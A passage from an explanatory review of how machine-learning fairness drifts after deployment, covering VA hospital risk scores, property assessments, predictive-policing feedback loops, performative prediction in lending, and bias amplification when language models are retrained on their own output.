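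The updates to the pneumonia model, however, improved calibration more for men than for women, so in later years the updated model had a larger calibration gap between the sexes than the original. Davis and colleagues think this is because men made up about 91% of the cases, so a correction chosen for the whole population mostly corrects for men. The readmission model showed a similar pattern, though it was not statistically significant.

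A hospital that followed this procedure would have had better predictions overall, but it could not have known from the overall figures whether a given update had made the model more or less fair.

### Where the theorem did not fit

If only base rates had changed, specificity would, by the theorem, have stayed the same in every group. For the readmission model, the formula gives a drop in predictive value from about 18% to 14.5% when the base rate falls from 9.3% to 7.3%, with no change in the error rates. But specificity drifted for both sexes in all three models, so the features of patients without complications must have changed.

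Changes in recorded diagnoses may explain how this happened. Renal failure appeared in 11.5% of cases in 2013 and 14.6% of later ones, and high blood pressure with complications rose from 5.9% to 10.5%. Patients may have been sicker, or doctors may have recorded illnesses more thoroughly. Either way, a model that raises its risk scores for these diagnoses would give higher scores to many people who then recovered normally. The readmission model caught a larger share of readmissions over time and its accuracy fell, as one would expect if scores had risen in general.

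A rise in scores can widen the gap between groups even if everyone's score rises by the same amount. Suppose 10% of healthy men and 4% of healthy women have scores just below the threshold. A small rise pushes all of them over it, adding 10 percentage points to the men's false positive rate and 4 to the women's. Men at VA hospitals had higher complication rates than women, so a larger share of them were probably near the threshold. This would also explain why rescaling the readmission scores brought the gap back down. Davis and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the pneumonia model, whose gap by sex did not respond to the updates.

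Schrouff and colleagues found a more complicated change when they tested a model for skin conditions from clinics in the United States on patients in Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 1 percentage point on the American data and about 13 points in Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, had a different mix of skin conditions even at the same age and sex, and had different images even for the same condition. None of the requirements for fairness to carry over was met. This was a change of place, but the same requirements apply to a change over time.

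Average performance doesn't show which patients a change in the population has harmed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that first searches for any subgroup whose results have become unacceptably worse, then tests which variables' changes explain the decline. Searching for subgroups first is useful because a hospital may not know in advance that its problem lies with, say, older women with kidney disease.

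### A fixed number of high-risk patients

The theorem also assumes a fixed threshold, and many organisations select a fixed number of people instead. The VA does this with its Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which ranks more than 5 million veterans in primary care by their risk of going into hospital or dying. Several VA offices treat the top 10% as high-risk. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed the version that predicts risk over 90 days. Its developers had trained it on data from 2016, and the VA put it into use in 2019. The researchers calculated scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked what happened to the veterans by the following March:

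| Share of all veterans, unless stated | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Went into hospital or died | 3.76% | 2.97% |
| Correctly flagged | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| Wrongly flagged | 8.17% | 8.57% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| True positive rate | 48% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Accuracy was the same in both years, but a flag was less likely to be correct in 2020, which amounted to about 18,300 more false positives. The change also affected a measure the VA uses to track its care, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. Among high-risk veterans who had such a visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020.

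Most of this follows from the VA flagging a fixed 10% of veterans. When fewer veterans fall seriously ill and the VA flags as many as before, more of those it flags are healthy. With 10% flagged, a base rate of 2.97% and a true positive rate of 48%, the selection-rate formula gives a false positive rate of 8.8%, which matches the observed rate. Kolla and colleagues also found changes in 19 of the model's inputs, mostly related to office visits, telephone care, hospital stays and laboratory results. But retraining the model without the inputs they suspected did not reduce the drift.

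The pandemic kept people out of hospitals, but it can explain only part of the decline they link to it. The base rate had already dropped from 3.9% to 3.1% in the 90 days from December 2019, most of which came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. The following winter, some veterans who needed a hospital bed may have stayed at home because of the pandemic, and correct warnings about them would then appear in the records as false positives.

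When the number of follow-up places is fixed, a change in one group also affects the other. In the earlier example, the hospital flagged 640 of its 2,000 patients. After the illness spread in group A, the same threshold would flag 760. If the hospital still had room for only 640 and chose among the 760 at random, an ill person in group B would have a 67% chance of a follow-up, down from 80%, even though nothing in group B had changed. In practice the hospital would raise the threshold. That could also break equalized odds, because groups rarely have the same share of people just above the old threshold.

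Kolla and colleagues followed veterans as a whole, while the University of Pennsylvania's *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* compares Black and white veterans. It summarises an analysis of 4.3 million veterans from 2016 and describes the CAN score as a measure of risk over one year. Black veterans had lower scores on average and a higher false negative rate, so the score more often missed those who were in danger. A difference in the number of illnesses was not the main cause, and the two groups' scores were equal once the researchers also matched veterans by age.

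The likely explanation is that the model relies heavily on age. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, age is the most influential input in the version that predicts death within a year, and Black veterans die younger than white veterans. A Black veteran of 60 may therefore be at higher risk than the score suggests. The Pennsylvania team tried reweighting the data, letting the effects of inputs differ by race, and fitting a separate model for each race. None of these reduced the gap in false negative rates, and the team concluded that it probably needed data on veterans' social circumstances.

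The analysis covers a single year, so it can't show whether the gap has changed since. A gap caused by an age difference should change as the two groups grow older. More people are also exposed to the gap. Among the veterans in Kolla and colleagues' data, the Black share rose from 17.6% to 18.8% in four years, an increase of about 49,000 people.

### Gaps that narrowed on their own

Drift can also reduce a gap. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, a home's property tax depends on the county assessor's valuation. The assessor revalues a third of the county each year, so each value normally stays fixed for three years while prices move. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) compared these values with sale prices. For years the county had valued cheap homes too high relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid tax at a higher rate.

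Liu measures this by how quickly the ratio of assessed value to sale price falls as the price rises. In the southern suburbs, the slope was −0.46 in 2017, which means that if one home sold for twice as much as another, its ratio was about 27% lower. While the 2017 values were still in force, the slope moved to −0.38, which reduced that difference to about 23%.

The cause was the housing market, where prices between 2017 and 2022 nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. Suppose the assessor values a $100,000 home at $110,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000, which is 110% and 90% of their prices. If the cheaper home's price rises by 20% and the other's by 5%, the same valuations are 92% and 86% of the new prices, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 6. The homes are the same and only their prices have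 changed, so this is a change in the relation between features and outcome.

The market also affected how well a new model appeared to work. In 2021 the assessor introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago, and it removed about half of the slope. In 2023 the same model was used in the southern suburbs and had no detectable effect on the slope there. By then, rising prices had already removed the part of the bias that lay between cheap and expensive neighbourhoods. Price growth in the cheapest neighbourhoods also dropped from 19% in 2022 to 4% in 2023, just as the new values took effect. The model had set values near the level that prices had recently reached, so they were too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, and the model valued homes there too low.

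Someone who had studied only Chicago would have judged the model far more favorably than someone who had studied only the southern suburbs. Liu's comparison covers only three regions, which makes the Chicago estimate less certain. Liu's explanation for why the new model was no more accurate than the old values in the south is plausible but unproven. Perfect assessments would not bring the slope to zero, because a home that happens to sell for an unusually high price has a low ratio even if the assessor valued it correctly.

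The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates at Barcelona's employment agency, Barcelona Activa, also narrowed, for reasons that are harder to identify. The agency's staff use a commercial platform called TalentClue to search for candidates and draw up shortlists. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy and found that the gap fell from about 6.5 percentage points to less than 1.3 between 2017 and 2022. The agency had no record of any retraining or deliberate correction.

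Part of the improvement came from the lower overall shortlisting rate, which fell from about 18% to 9%, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy. Halving both rates would by itself have cut the gap to a little over 3 points. But the ratio between the rates also improved. If there were about as many women as men in both years, the lower rate was roughly 69% of the higher one in 2017 and 87% in 2022.

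Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much of this came from the candidates, the staff or the platform. The records contain no qualifications or work experience, and nobody kept the search terms that staff used. TalentClue's matching rules are secret even from the agency, so an unannounced update to them could have produced the same pattern in the records as a change in the candidates.

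## How a system's decisions distort the data it later learns from

A model's decisions can change the data used to train its successor. Other changes in the data come from events that happen whether or not anyone uses a model, such as the spread of an illness or a rise in house prices.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender, like the call centre, never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which applicants have a recorded outcome, or label.

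With selective labels, a lender can correct only one of its two kinds of mistake. If it overrates a group, it makes the loans, sees the defaults and becomes stricter, but if it underrates a group, it refuses the applicants and gets no repayment data that could show it was wrong.

This distortion harms small groups most. Suppose a bank lends to people in an occupation only if at least 70% of its past borrowers in that occupation repaid. Among occupations with a true repayment rate of 80%, those common in group A have 100 past borrowers each, and those common in group B have ten. By chance alone, the recorded rate will fall below 70% for about 12% of these group B occupations and fewer than 1% of the group A ones. The bank will stop lending to people in those occupations, so it will get no new repayment data that could reveal the mistake. If chance instead makes a bad occupation look good,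 the bank will keep lending and discover the mistake within a few years.

The bank could test its judgment by lending to a few randomly chosen rejected applicants. This costs money, and a default also hurts the borrower. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, note that such experiments raise ethical concerns in some fields, for example if a judge decided bail by tossing a coin.

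### Patrols that follow records, and records that follow patrols

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. Residents report some of the recorded crimes, and officers discover others on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where they go, so the records of crimes they discover have selective labels too.

The best-known product, PredPol, adapts a formula for earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into squares and forecasts the crime rate in each:

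λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual rate, and the sum adds a boost for each earlier crime recorded there, at time tᵢ. The parameter θ sets the size of the boost, and ω sets how quickly it fades. The formula uses only police records, so it forecasts where police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey and a computer-generated population of the city to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use was spread across Oakland, but police had recorded drug crimes mostly in two areas with largely non-white, low-income residents. The algorithm learned from the police records and would have sent patrols to much the same areas. Isaac (2018) reports in *Human in the Loop* that it would have targeted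 Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

Lum and Isaac then simulated the feedback. They assumed a 20% chance per day that officers would discover additional crimes in a targeted square, and added these crimes to the records. The forecasts for the targeted squares rose relative to those for the rest of the city. Lum summarizes the work in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), writing that police go back to the same places because they went there before.

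Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and used crime reports rather than arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest, and that the loop would arise even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. Both replies are sound, but the loop depends on the extra discoveries that the study assumed. The news organisation The Markup (2021) also pointed out that the study used no forecasts that a police force had acted on.

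Older research that Isaac reviews suggests the assumption fits some crimes better than others. After New York's police changed their strategy in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, mostly in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Drug use is very unlikely to have grown twentyfold, so these records mainly reflect enforcement. The link between policing and recorded crime is much weaker for thefts from households, which victims usually notice themselves. A study of 26 large American cities found that 10% more officers per resident raised the reporting rate by about 1.5%.

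### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to two districts and one police officer. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in district A and a black ball for every one in district B. Each day, a commander draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the commander adds another ball of the same colour. The goal is for each district's share of the visits to equal its share of the crime.

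Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either district, so the correct split is 50–50. The urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because police used to visit district A more often. District A will then receive 60% of the visits and, on average, produce 60% of the new records. Its expected share stays at 60% however many records are added, so on average new data neither worsens nor corrects the old imbalance. The share it actually settles at is random and will probably lie between 50% and 70%.

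Suppose the chance is 10% in district A and 11% in district B, so B should get 52.4% of the visits. If the urn starts with equal numbers, 52.4% of the new balls will be black. Once black balls make up 52.4% of the urn, they will make up 54.8% of the new balls. The share of black balls therefore keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that district B eventually receives all the visits.

The proof concerns the very long run, which the urn may take extremely long to reach. The records of districts A and B grow like savings accounts that pay 10% and 11% interest. If they start out equal, B's records are only about twice A's by the time A's have grown a thousandfold, so B still gets only about two thirds of the visits. Dropping old records speeds this up, and real systems drop them because they train on data from a limited period. In a simulation with Oakland data, each record had a 1% chance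 of being dropped each day. Within 1,000 days, almost all patrols went to one of two districts, although it had only 57% of their combined crime.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. The formulas in the paper give these long-run shares of visits for district B:

| Records used | Crime rates of 10% and 10% | Crime rates of 10% and 11% |
|---|---|---|
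| Correct share | 50% | 52.4% |
| Discovered crimes only | Random, depends on starting records | 100% |
| Discovered and reported crimes, equally weighted | 50% | 53.6% |
| Discovered crimes only, corrected | 50% | 52.4% |

In this example, residents' reports reduce the error from about 48 percentage points to just over 1, though Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove it entirely. However, the model assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

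The correction in the last row discards discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If district A gets 90% of the visits, the correction discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, the number of records kept is proportional to the share of visits times the share of records kept, which is 0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B, so both districts add the same number. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, new records arrive in a ratio of 10 to 11 whatever the current split, so the urn approaches the correct split.

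A police force could use this correction without changing the software, since it only filters the input records. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's input in a simulation, its forecasts kept fluctuating around the correct split. They warn that the method may fail if officers record crime, or residents report it, more completely in one district than in the other.

### Policing loops in Baltimore and Los Angeles

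Two districts are a drastic simplification of a city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols across Baltimore using the city's 2019 crime records. The study compared PredPol with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. It tested each method in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported crimes.

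Hot-spot policing, the older method, also had feedback loops. PredPol distributed patrols more evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods than either version of hot-spot policing in five of the eight settings, and it detected the most crime in seven. But PredPol's bias tended to grow faster. Inequality between individual neighbourhoods increased in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with hot-spot policing based on a month of records, and in three with hot-spot policing based on a longer history.

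The racial gap in patrols was less predictable, and with PredPol it widened in only four settings. When the software used records of aggravated assault, patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes they mostly shifted towards white ones. Some gaps narrowed because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, so they might have widened again in a longer simulation.

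In their Baltimore simulation, Semsar and colleagues assumed that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, and they ignored any effect of patrols on crime. They describe an earlier simulation, based on Bogotá, in which reporting rates varied by district. In that simulation, the software predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely went to the police.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports on a randomised trial of real patrols in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers in three police divisions received a map of 20 small areas to patrol. Each day was randomly assigned to use areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The algorithm used only reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. The shares of arrests by ethnic group did not differ significantly between algorithm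 days and analyst days. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the target areas on algorithm days. But those areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

These results are reassuring about the immediate effect of the maps, but they can't rule out a feedback loop. The same divisions used the algorithm on some days and the analyst on others, chosen at random, so any distortion that built up in the crime records would have affected both. The trial also compared the algorithm with another way of choosing hot spots, not with ordinary patrols. Brantingham and Mohler had founded PredPol, which gave them an interest in the result. Isaac adds that the lack of a significant difference does not prove there was none.

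The trial also points to a loop that corrects itself. Crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps, though the trial could not establish that they worked better than the analysts'. If patrols prevent burglaries, residents report fewer of them, and the forecast for that area falls. But reports can also drop because residents no longer trust the police. One study that Isaac cites estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

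*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists feedback loops among the risks of predicting crime hot spots. It cites an investigation by The Markup, which found that American neighbourhoods without a white majority often received far more crime predictions than majority-white ones. A feedback loop could cause this gap, but so could records that were biased from the start or real differences in crime. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need several years of forecasts, patrol data and crime records from one city, and the companies that make these systems have released little of their data.

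### What a platform chooses to show

Recommendation systems create a similar problem, because people rarely respond to something they never see. Suppose a social network suggests accounts to follow, and 10% of the people who see an account follow it, regardless of its owner's group. If the network shows group A's accounts 900 times and group B's 100 times, group A gains 90 followers and group B gains 10. A model trained on these totals would rate group A as nine times as popular.

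Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions made popularity more unequal, according to a 2016 analysis cited in *COPF* (Li and Zou, 2026). The analysis concerned popular and less popular accounts, not race or sex, but a group with few popular accounts would probably lose out.

Li and Zou's remedy resembles the correction for patrols. The platform shows some accounts at random and records how likely it was to show each one. It can then give more weight to responses to rarely shown accounts and estimate how much each group benefits from being shown. In tests on two benchmark datasets and one simulated one, the method reduced the largest temporary gaps between groups and made the recommendations only slightly less useful.

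### Predictions that change the outcome

Besides affecting which outcomes are recorded, a decision can change the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

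Their theory treats the data as dependent on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using it. An organisation that regularly retrains picks the model that best fits the data its last model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₜ)

A model is stable if this step returns the same model. Its predictions then fit the world that it has helped to create.

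In a version of the paper's simplest example, suppose that 62% of group B's borrowers and 38% of group A's would default if the bank charged everyone the same interest rate. Each percentage point by which the bank's forecast for a group exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to that group's default rate, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2 points. The bank first forecasts 62% for group B and charges it more, so 64.4% default. It retrains and forecasts 64.4%, and the default rate rises to 64.9%. With repeated retraining, the default rates settle at 65% for group B and 35% for group A.

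At that point the bank's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so a fairness audit that checked only calibration would find nothing wrong, even though they have widened the gap between the groups from 24 to 30 percentage points.

A stable model may not have the lowest error. In this example, the bank would minimise its squared error by forecasting 70% for group B, although only 66% would then default. The exaggerated forecast makes defaults more common and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the 4-point overestimate adds. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to make group B's prospects worse.

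Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining may never converge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review of later work, describes similar results for several organisations that retrain at the same time and for models trained on their own output.

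### How fair lending can raise or lower credit scores

A fairness rule changes who gets a loan, so it also affects people's later finances. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this effect over a single round of lending, in which repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused a loan leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a repaid loan adds 50 points and a default takes away 100. A loan then raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it wants a chance of at least 80%. Of 100 people in group B, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance, 30 have a 50% chance and 30 have a 30% chance. If the bank lends to the safest people first, the group's average score changes as follows:

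| Share of group B that gets a loan | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +7 |
| 40% | +8 |
| 60% | +3 |
| 71% | about 0 |
| 80% | −5 |

The effect of demographic parity on group B depends on the bank's lending rate for group A. If that rate is 40%, the rule helps group B. At 60%, group B still gains, but less than it would have without the rule. At 80%, the rule lowers group B's scores.

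Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. In some settings, demographic parity lowers the score and equal opportunity does not. In their model, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, under a mild assumption that holds because the bank is more cautious than the borrowers need it to be. But it may deny many people loans that would have helped them.

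Selective labels may lead the bank to underestimate how many people in group B would repay. If so, the case for a fairness rule is stronger, because some of the people the bank considers too risky would benefit from a loan and the rule is less likely to cause harm.

Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether such a rule can also benefit the lender. On old data, a fairer policy usually costs the lender money. But if borrowers who would otherwise have been refused repay and improve their scores, they may be better customers when they return. The researchers prove that some weight on fairness can then leave the lender no worse off and the disadvantaged group better off. This requires that applicants at the lender's break-even point cost it less in future if accepted than if rejected.

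They also found that a lender can appear more successful because its applicants have become less creditworthy, if it judges itself by how many wrong decisions it makes rather than how much money it makes. For instance, it's easy to classify a group correctly when nearly everyone in it would default.

Both studies used real credit scores but made assumptions about how loans would change those scores. They show which outcomes are possible, but they don't show how often fairness rules have helped or harmed actual borrowers.

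### When successful help makes a model look unfair

Hospitals predict illness in order to prevent it, so a useful prediction should often lead to care that keeps it from coming true. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) show in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* that, as a result, a model that met a fairness measure in training can fail it once deployed, even if the patients are the same as before.

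Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B, and 200 in each group will return as emergencies unless they get extra help. In both groups, a model flags 80% of these 200 patients and 20% of the other 800, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. The hospital gives extra help to everyone the model flags. The help prevents three quarters of the emergencies among flagged patients in group A but only one quarter in group B, perhaps because group B's patients live further from the clinic.

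| | Both groups, without help | Group A, with help | Group B, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 200 | 80 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

Every prevented emergency now counts as a false positive. Demographic parity still holds because it doesn't depend on outcomes, but equalized odds and predictive parity fail. By these two measures, the model serves group A worse, although group A has benefited most. Extra care for veterans with high CAN scores may likewise have contributed to the score's falling predictive value.

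A model retrained on these records would learn that patients like those in group A are at low risk and might stop flagging them. They would then lose the help that had kept them well, their emergencies would return, and a later version would have to flag them again.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging a model by what would have happened without the intervention. By that standard, the model in the example would still have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. But the hospital can't see what would have happened to the patients it helped if it hadn't helped them. It could withhold help from some flagged patients at random, which would be hard to justify if the help works. Otherwise it has to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, which is reliable only if the records include everything doctors considered when deciding whom to help.

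## What happens when models learn from text written by models

A bank's or hospital's model affects its successor through decisions about people. A language model can affect its successor more directly, because its output can become training data. Suppose companies use a chatbot to write staff profiles for their websites, and the share of nurses who are women is slightly higher in these profiles than in the chatbot's training text. A developer who later collects web text to train a new model will collect these profiles too. The new model then learns from slightly more skewed text, and its own output may be even more skewed.

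### Copying a majority or exaggerating it

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) is an early general account of how this loop affects bias. In its setting, people keep posting photographs online. Some tag theirs by hand and others let a model do it. After each round, the developer adds the new photographs to the old ones and retrains the model on the whole collection.

In one example, the collection contains photographs of women who work in health care. Two thirds are tagged "nurse" and the rest "doctor", and nothing in the pictures shows which is right. A model that always picks the more common tag labels every woman a nurse. If the collection doubles in size with new photographs tagged by this model, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that picks tags at random, in the proportions it learned, keeps the share at 67%. But the random model is right only 56%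 of the time, compared with 67% for the other, so a developer who chose by accuracy would choose the model that amplifies the bias.

In the version published in 2023, Taori and Hashimoto call a training method faithful if the bias in a model's output stays close to the bias in its training data. Let δ be the largest difference between the two, and let h be the share of each round's new data that comes from people. They prove that the model's bias stays within δ/h of the bias in the original human data, however many rounds the loop runs.

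The formula comes from balancing the two sources of new data. Suppose the human data have bias b₀ and the collection has settled at bias b. The model then adds data with a bias of at most b + δ, so in the worst case

b = h × b₀ + (1 − h) × (b + δ)

which gives b + δ = b₀ + δ/h. If each model exaggerates a skew by 2 percentage points, the total increase is at most 2.2 points when people produce 90% of the new data, 4 points when they produce half and 10 points when they produce a fifth. Without new human data, there is no limit. The proof assumes that people's own data never change and that more training data doesn't make models less faithful.

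Experiments with images fitted the theory. In a collection where half the pictures showed dogs, the first model's labels nearly matched the data. After 90 rounds in which models labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. In pictures of activities that the data associated with women, the original labels described 70% of the people as female, but the first model did so for 90%. The figure was 97% after 16 rounds, and it still reached 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. For activities associated with men, the share labelled female fell below 10%. Because the first model was already off by 20 points for the activities associated with women, the formula's limit was above 100% and did not exclude any possible result.

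With text, the result depended on how the model chose its words. The researchers ran the loop for 13 rounds with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which wrote 80% of the new text. When the model picked words at random, roughly according to their probabilities, the average number of quotation marks per output (a sign of repetitive text) rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most likely sequence of words, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. With this search, the share of toxic text also fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, further below the 23% in the human text. So the loop can also reduce content that the first model already underproduces.

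Random sampling reflects a model's learned probabilities only if the developer doesn't adjust them. Many systems have a setting called temperature, and values below 1 make likely words even more likely. If the odds of "nurse" over "doctor" are 2 to 1, a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 4 to 1, and the share of "nurse" rises from 67% to 80%.

### Model collapse and rare cases

When no new human text is added, models trained on other models' text lose information, even if each model learns the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Suppose one biography in 1,000 describes a male midwife, and a model writes 1,000 new biographies, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of describing one. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, and a later model trained only on these biographies would have no example to learn from. A detail found in one biography in 100 would almost certainly survive.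 Researchers call the gradual loss of rare cases, and the decline in quality that comes with it, model collapse. It probably harms small groups most, because much of what is typical of them is rare in the data as a whole.

Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, studied the loop with logic expressions, which a program can check for correctness. The output stayed correct but became less varied, so a developer who tested only for correct answers would have missed the change. Fresh data slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it.

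Bias can also grow without model collapse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, repeatedly trained GPT-2 on news text it had written, and the model became more right-leaning even when they kept collapse under control.

### Five rounds of model-written biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether the loop amplifies stereotypes about jobs. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by current standards. They first trained it on 27,752 short, human-written biographies covering 28 professions. Then they had the model write a new set, trained on that set, and repeated the process for five rounds.

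The researchers compared two ways of writing the biographies. In seeded generation, the model received the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography and completed it, so about half of the text was still human-written. In few-shot generation, it received three real biographies as examples and wrote an entirely new one.

They also compared two training regimes. In the recursive regime, they kept training the same model, so the effects of every round accumulated in it. In the iterative regime, they trained a fresh copy of the starting model on each round's text, and that copy wrote the text for the next round.

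To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies and made it choose between the right profession and a similar one. For each profession, the equal-opportunity gap is the difference between the shares of men's and women's biographies that the model classified correctly. The researchers squared the 28 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, so large gaps count most and it doesn't matter which sex they favour. They also tracked the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Every setting began with a gap of 13.2 points and an MMLU score of 42.1:

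| Training text and regime | Highest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, recursive | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Few-shot, recursive | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Seeded, iterative | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Few-shot, iterative | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |
| Human text only, same model (four further rounds) | 13.2 | 12.6 | 34.6 |

The last row is the control. Repeatedly training the model on the same human biographies did not widen the gap, so the model-written text must have widened it in the other settings.

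In the seeded recursive setting, attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gaps. The gap for attorneys grew from 21 to 49 points in favour of men, and the gap for nurses from 9 to 43 points in favour of women. The wrong answer was "paralegal" for an attorney and "physician" for a nurse, so the errors followed familiar stereotypes. The gap for interior designers shrank from 30 points to 21.

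The sampling temperature of 0.9 may explain part of the amplification, because it slightly exaggerates majorities. If a model wrote all the text, five rounds at this setting would turn odds of 2 to 1 into about 3.2 to 1. The researchers trained only on text generated at this temperature, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

### Whether fairness fails before general ability

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does, which they call "fairness collapse". The first round supports this claim. With seeded text, the gap rose to 15.8 points in the recursive regime and 17.5 in the iterative one, while the MMLU score stayed at about 42. Later rounds of the recursive regime don't fit the claim as well. By the third round, the MMLU score had dropped to 35.5 while the gap was still 15.9, and the gap jumped to 20.4 only in the fourth. By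 the end, the model had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on MMLU.

The researchers also report that perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and text written by a model is usually easier for a model to predict. Perplexity also improved in the control, to 12.0, while the MMLU score fell. Better perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a model is still working well.

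In the control, which used only human text, the MMLU score still fell to 34.6. Most of the loss of general knowledge in the seeded recursive setting therefore probably came from repeatedly training a small model on short biographies, rather than from the model-written text.

In the few-shot recursive setting, the gap between men and women rose to 18.8 points in the second round and then returned almost to its starting point. By then the model did no better than guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy at recognising professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. A model that guesses at random has no gap, so a gap can narrow because the model has become useless. An auditor who compared only the first and last overall gaps would also have missed large changes within professions. The gap for attorneys had almost vanished, but the gap for nurses had grown from 9 to 29 points and the gap for teachers from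 less than 1 to 25.

Other measures of bias also gave conflicting results. In the seeded recursive setting, a score based on gender stereotypes doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. But on a test with pairs of nearly identical sentences, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6%. The equal-opportunity gap also moved by 3 or 4 points between rounds for no obvious reason, so small differences between the settings mean little. The more reliable finding is that the gap was larger than in the control in every round of all four settings with model-written text.

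### Larger models and mixed data

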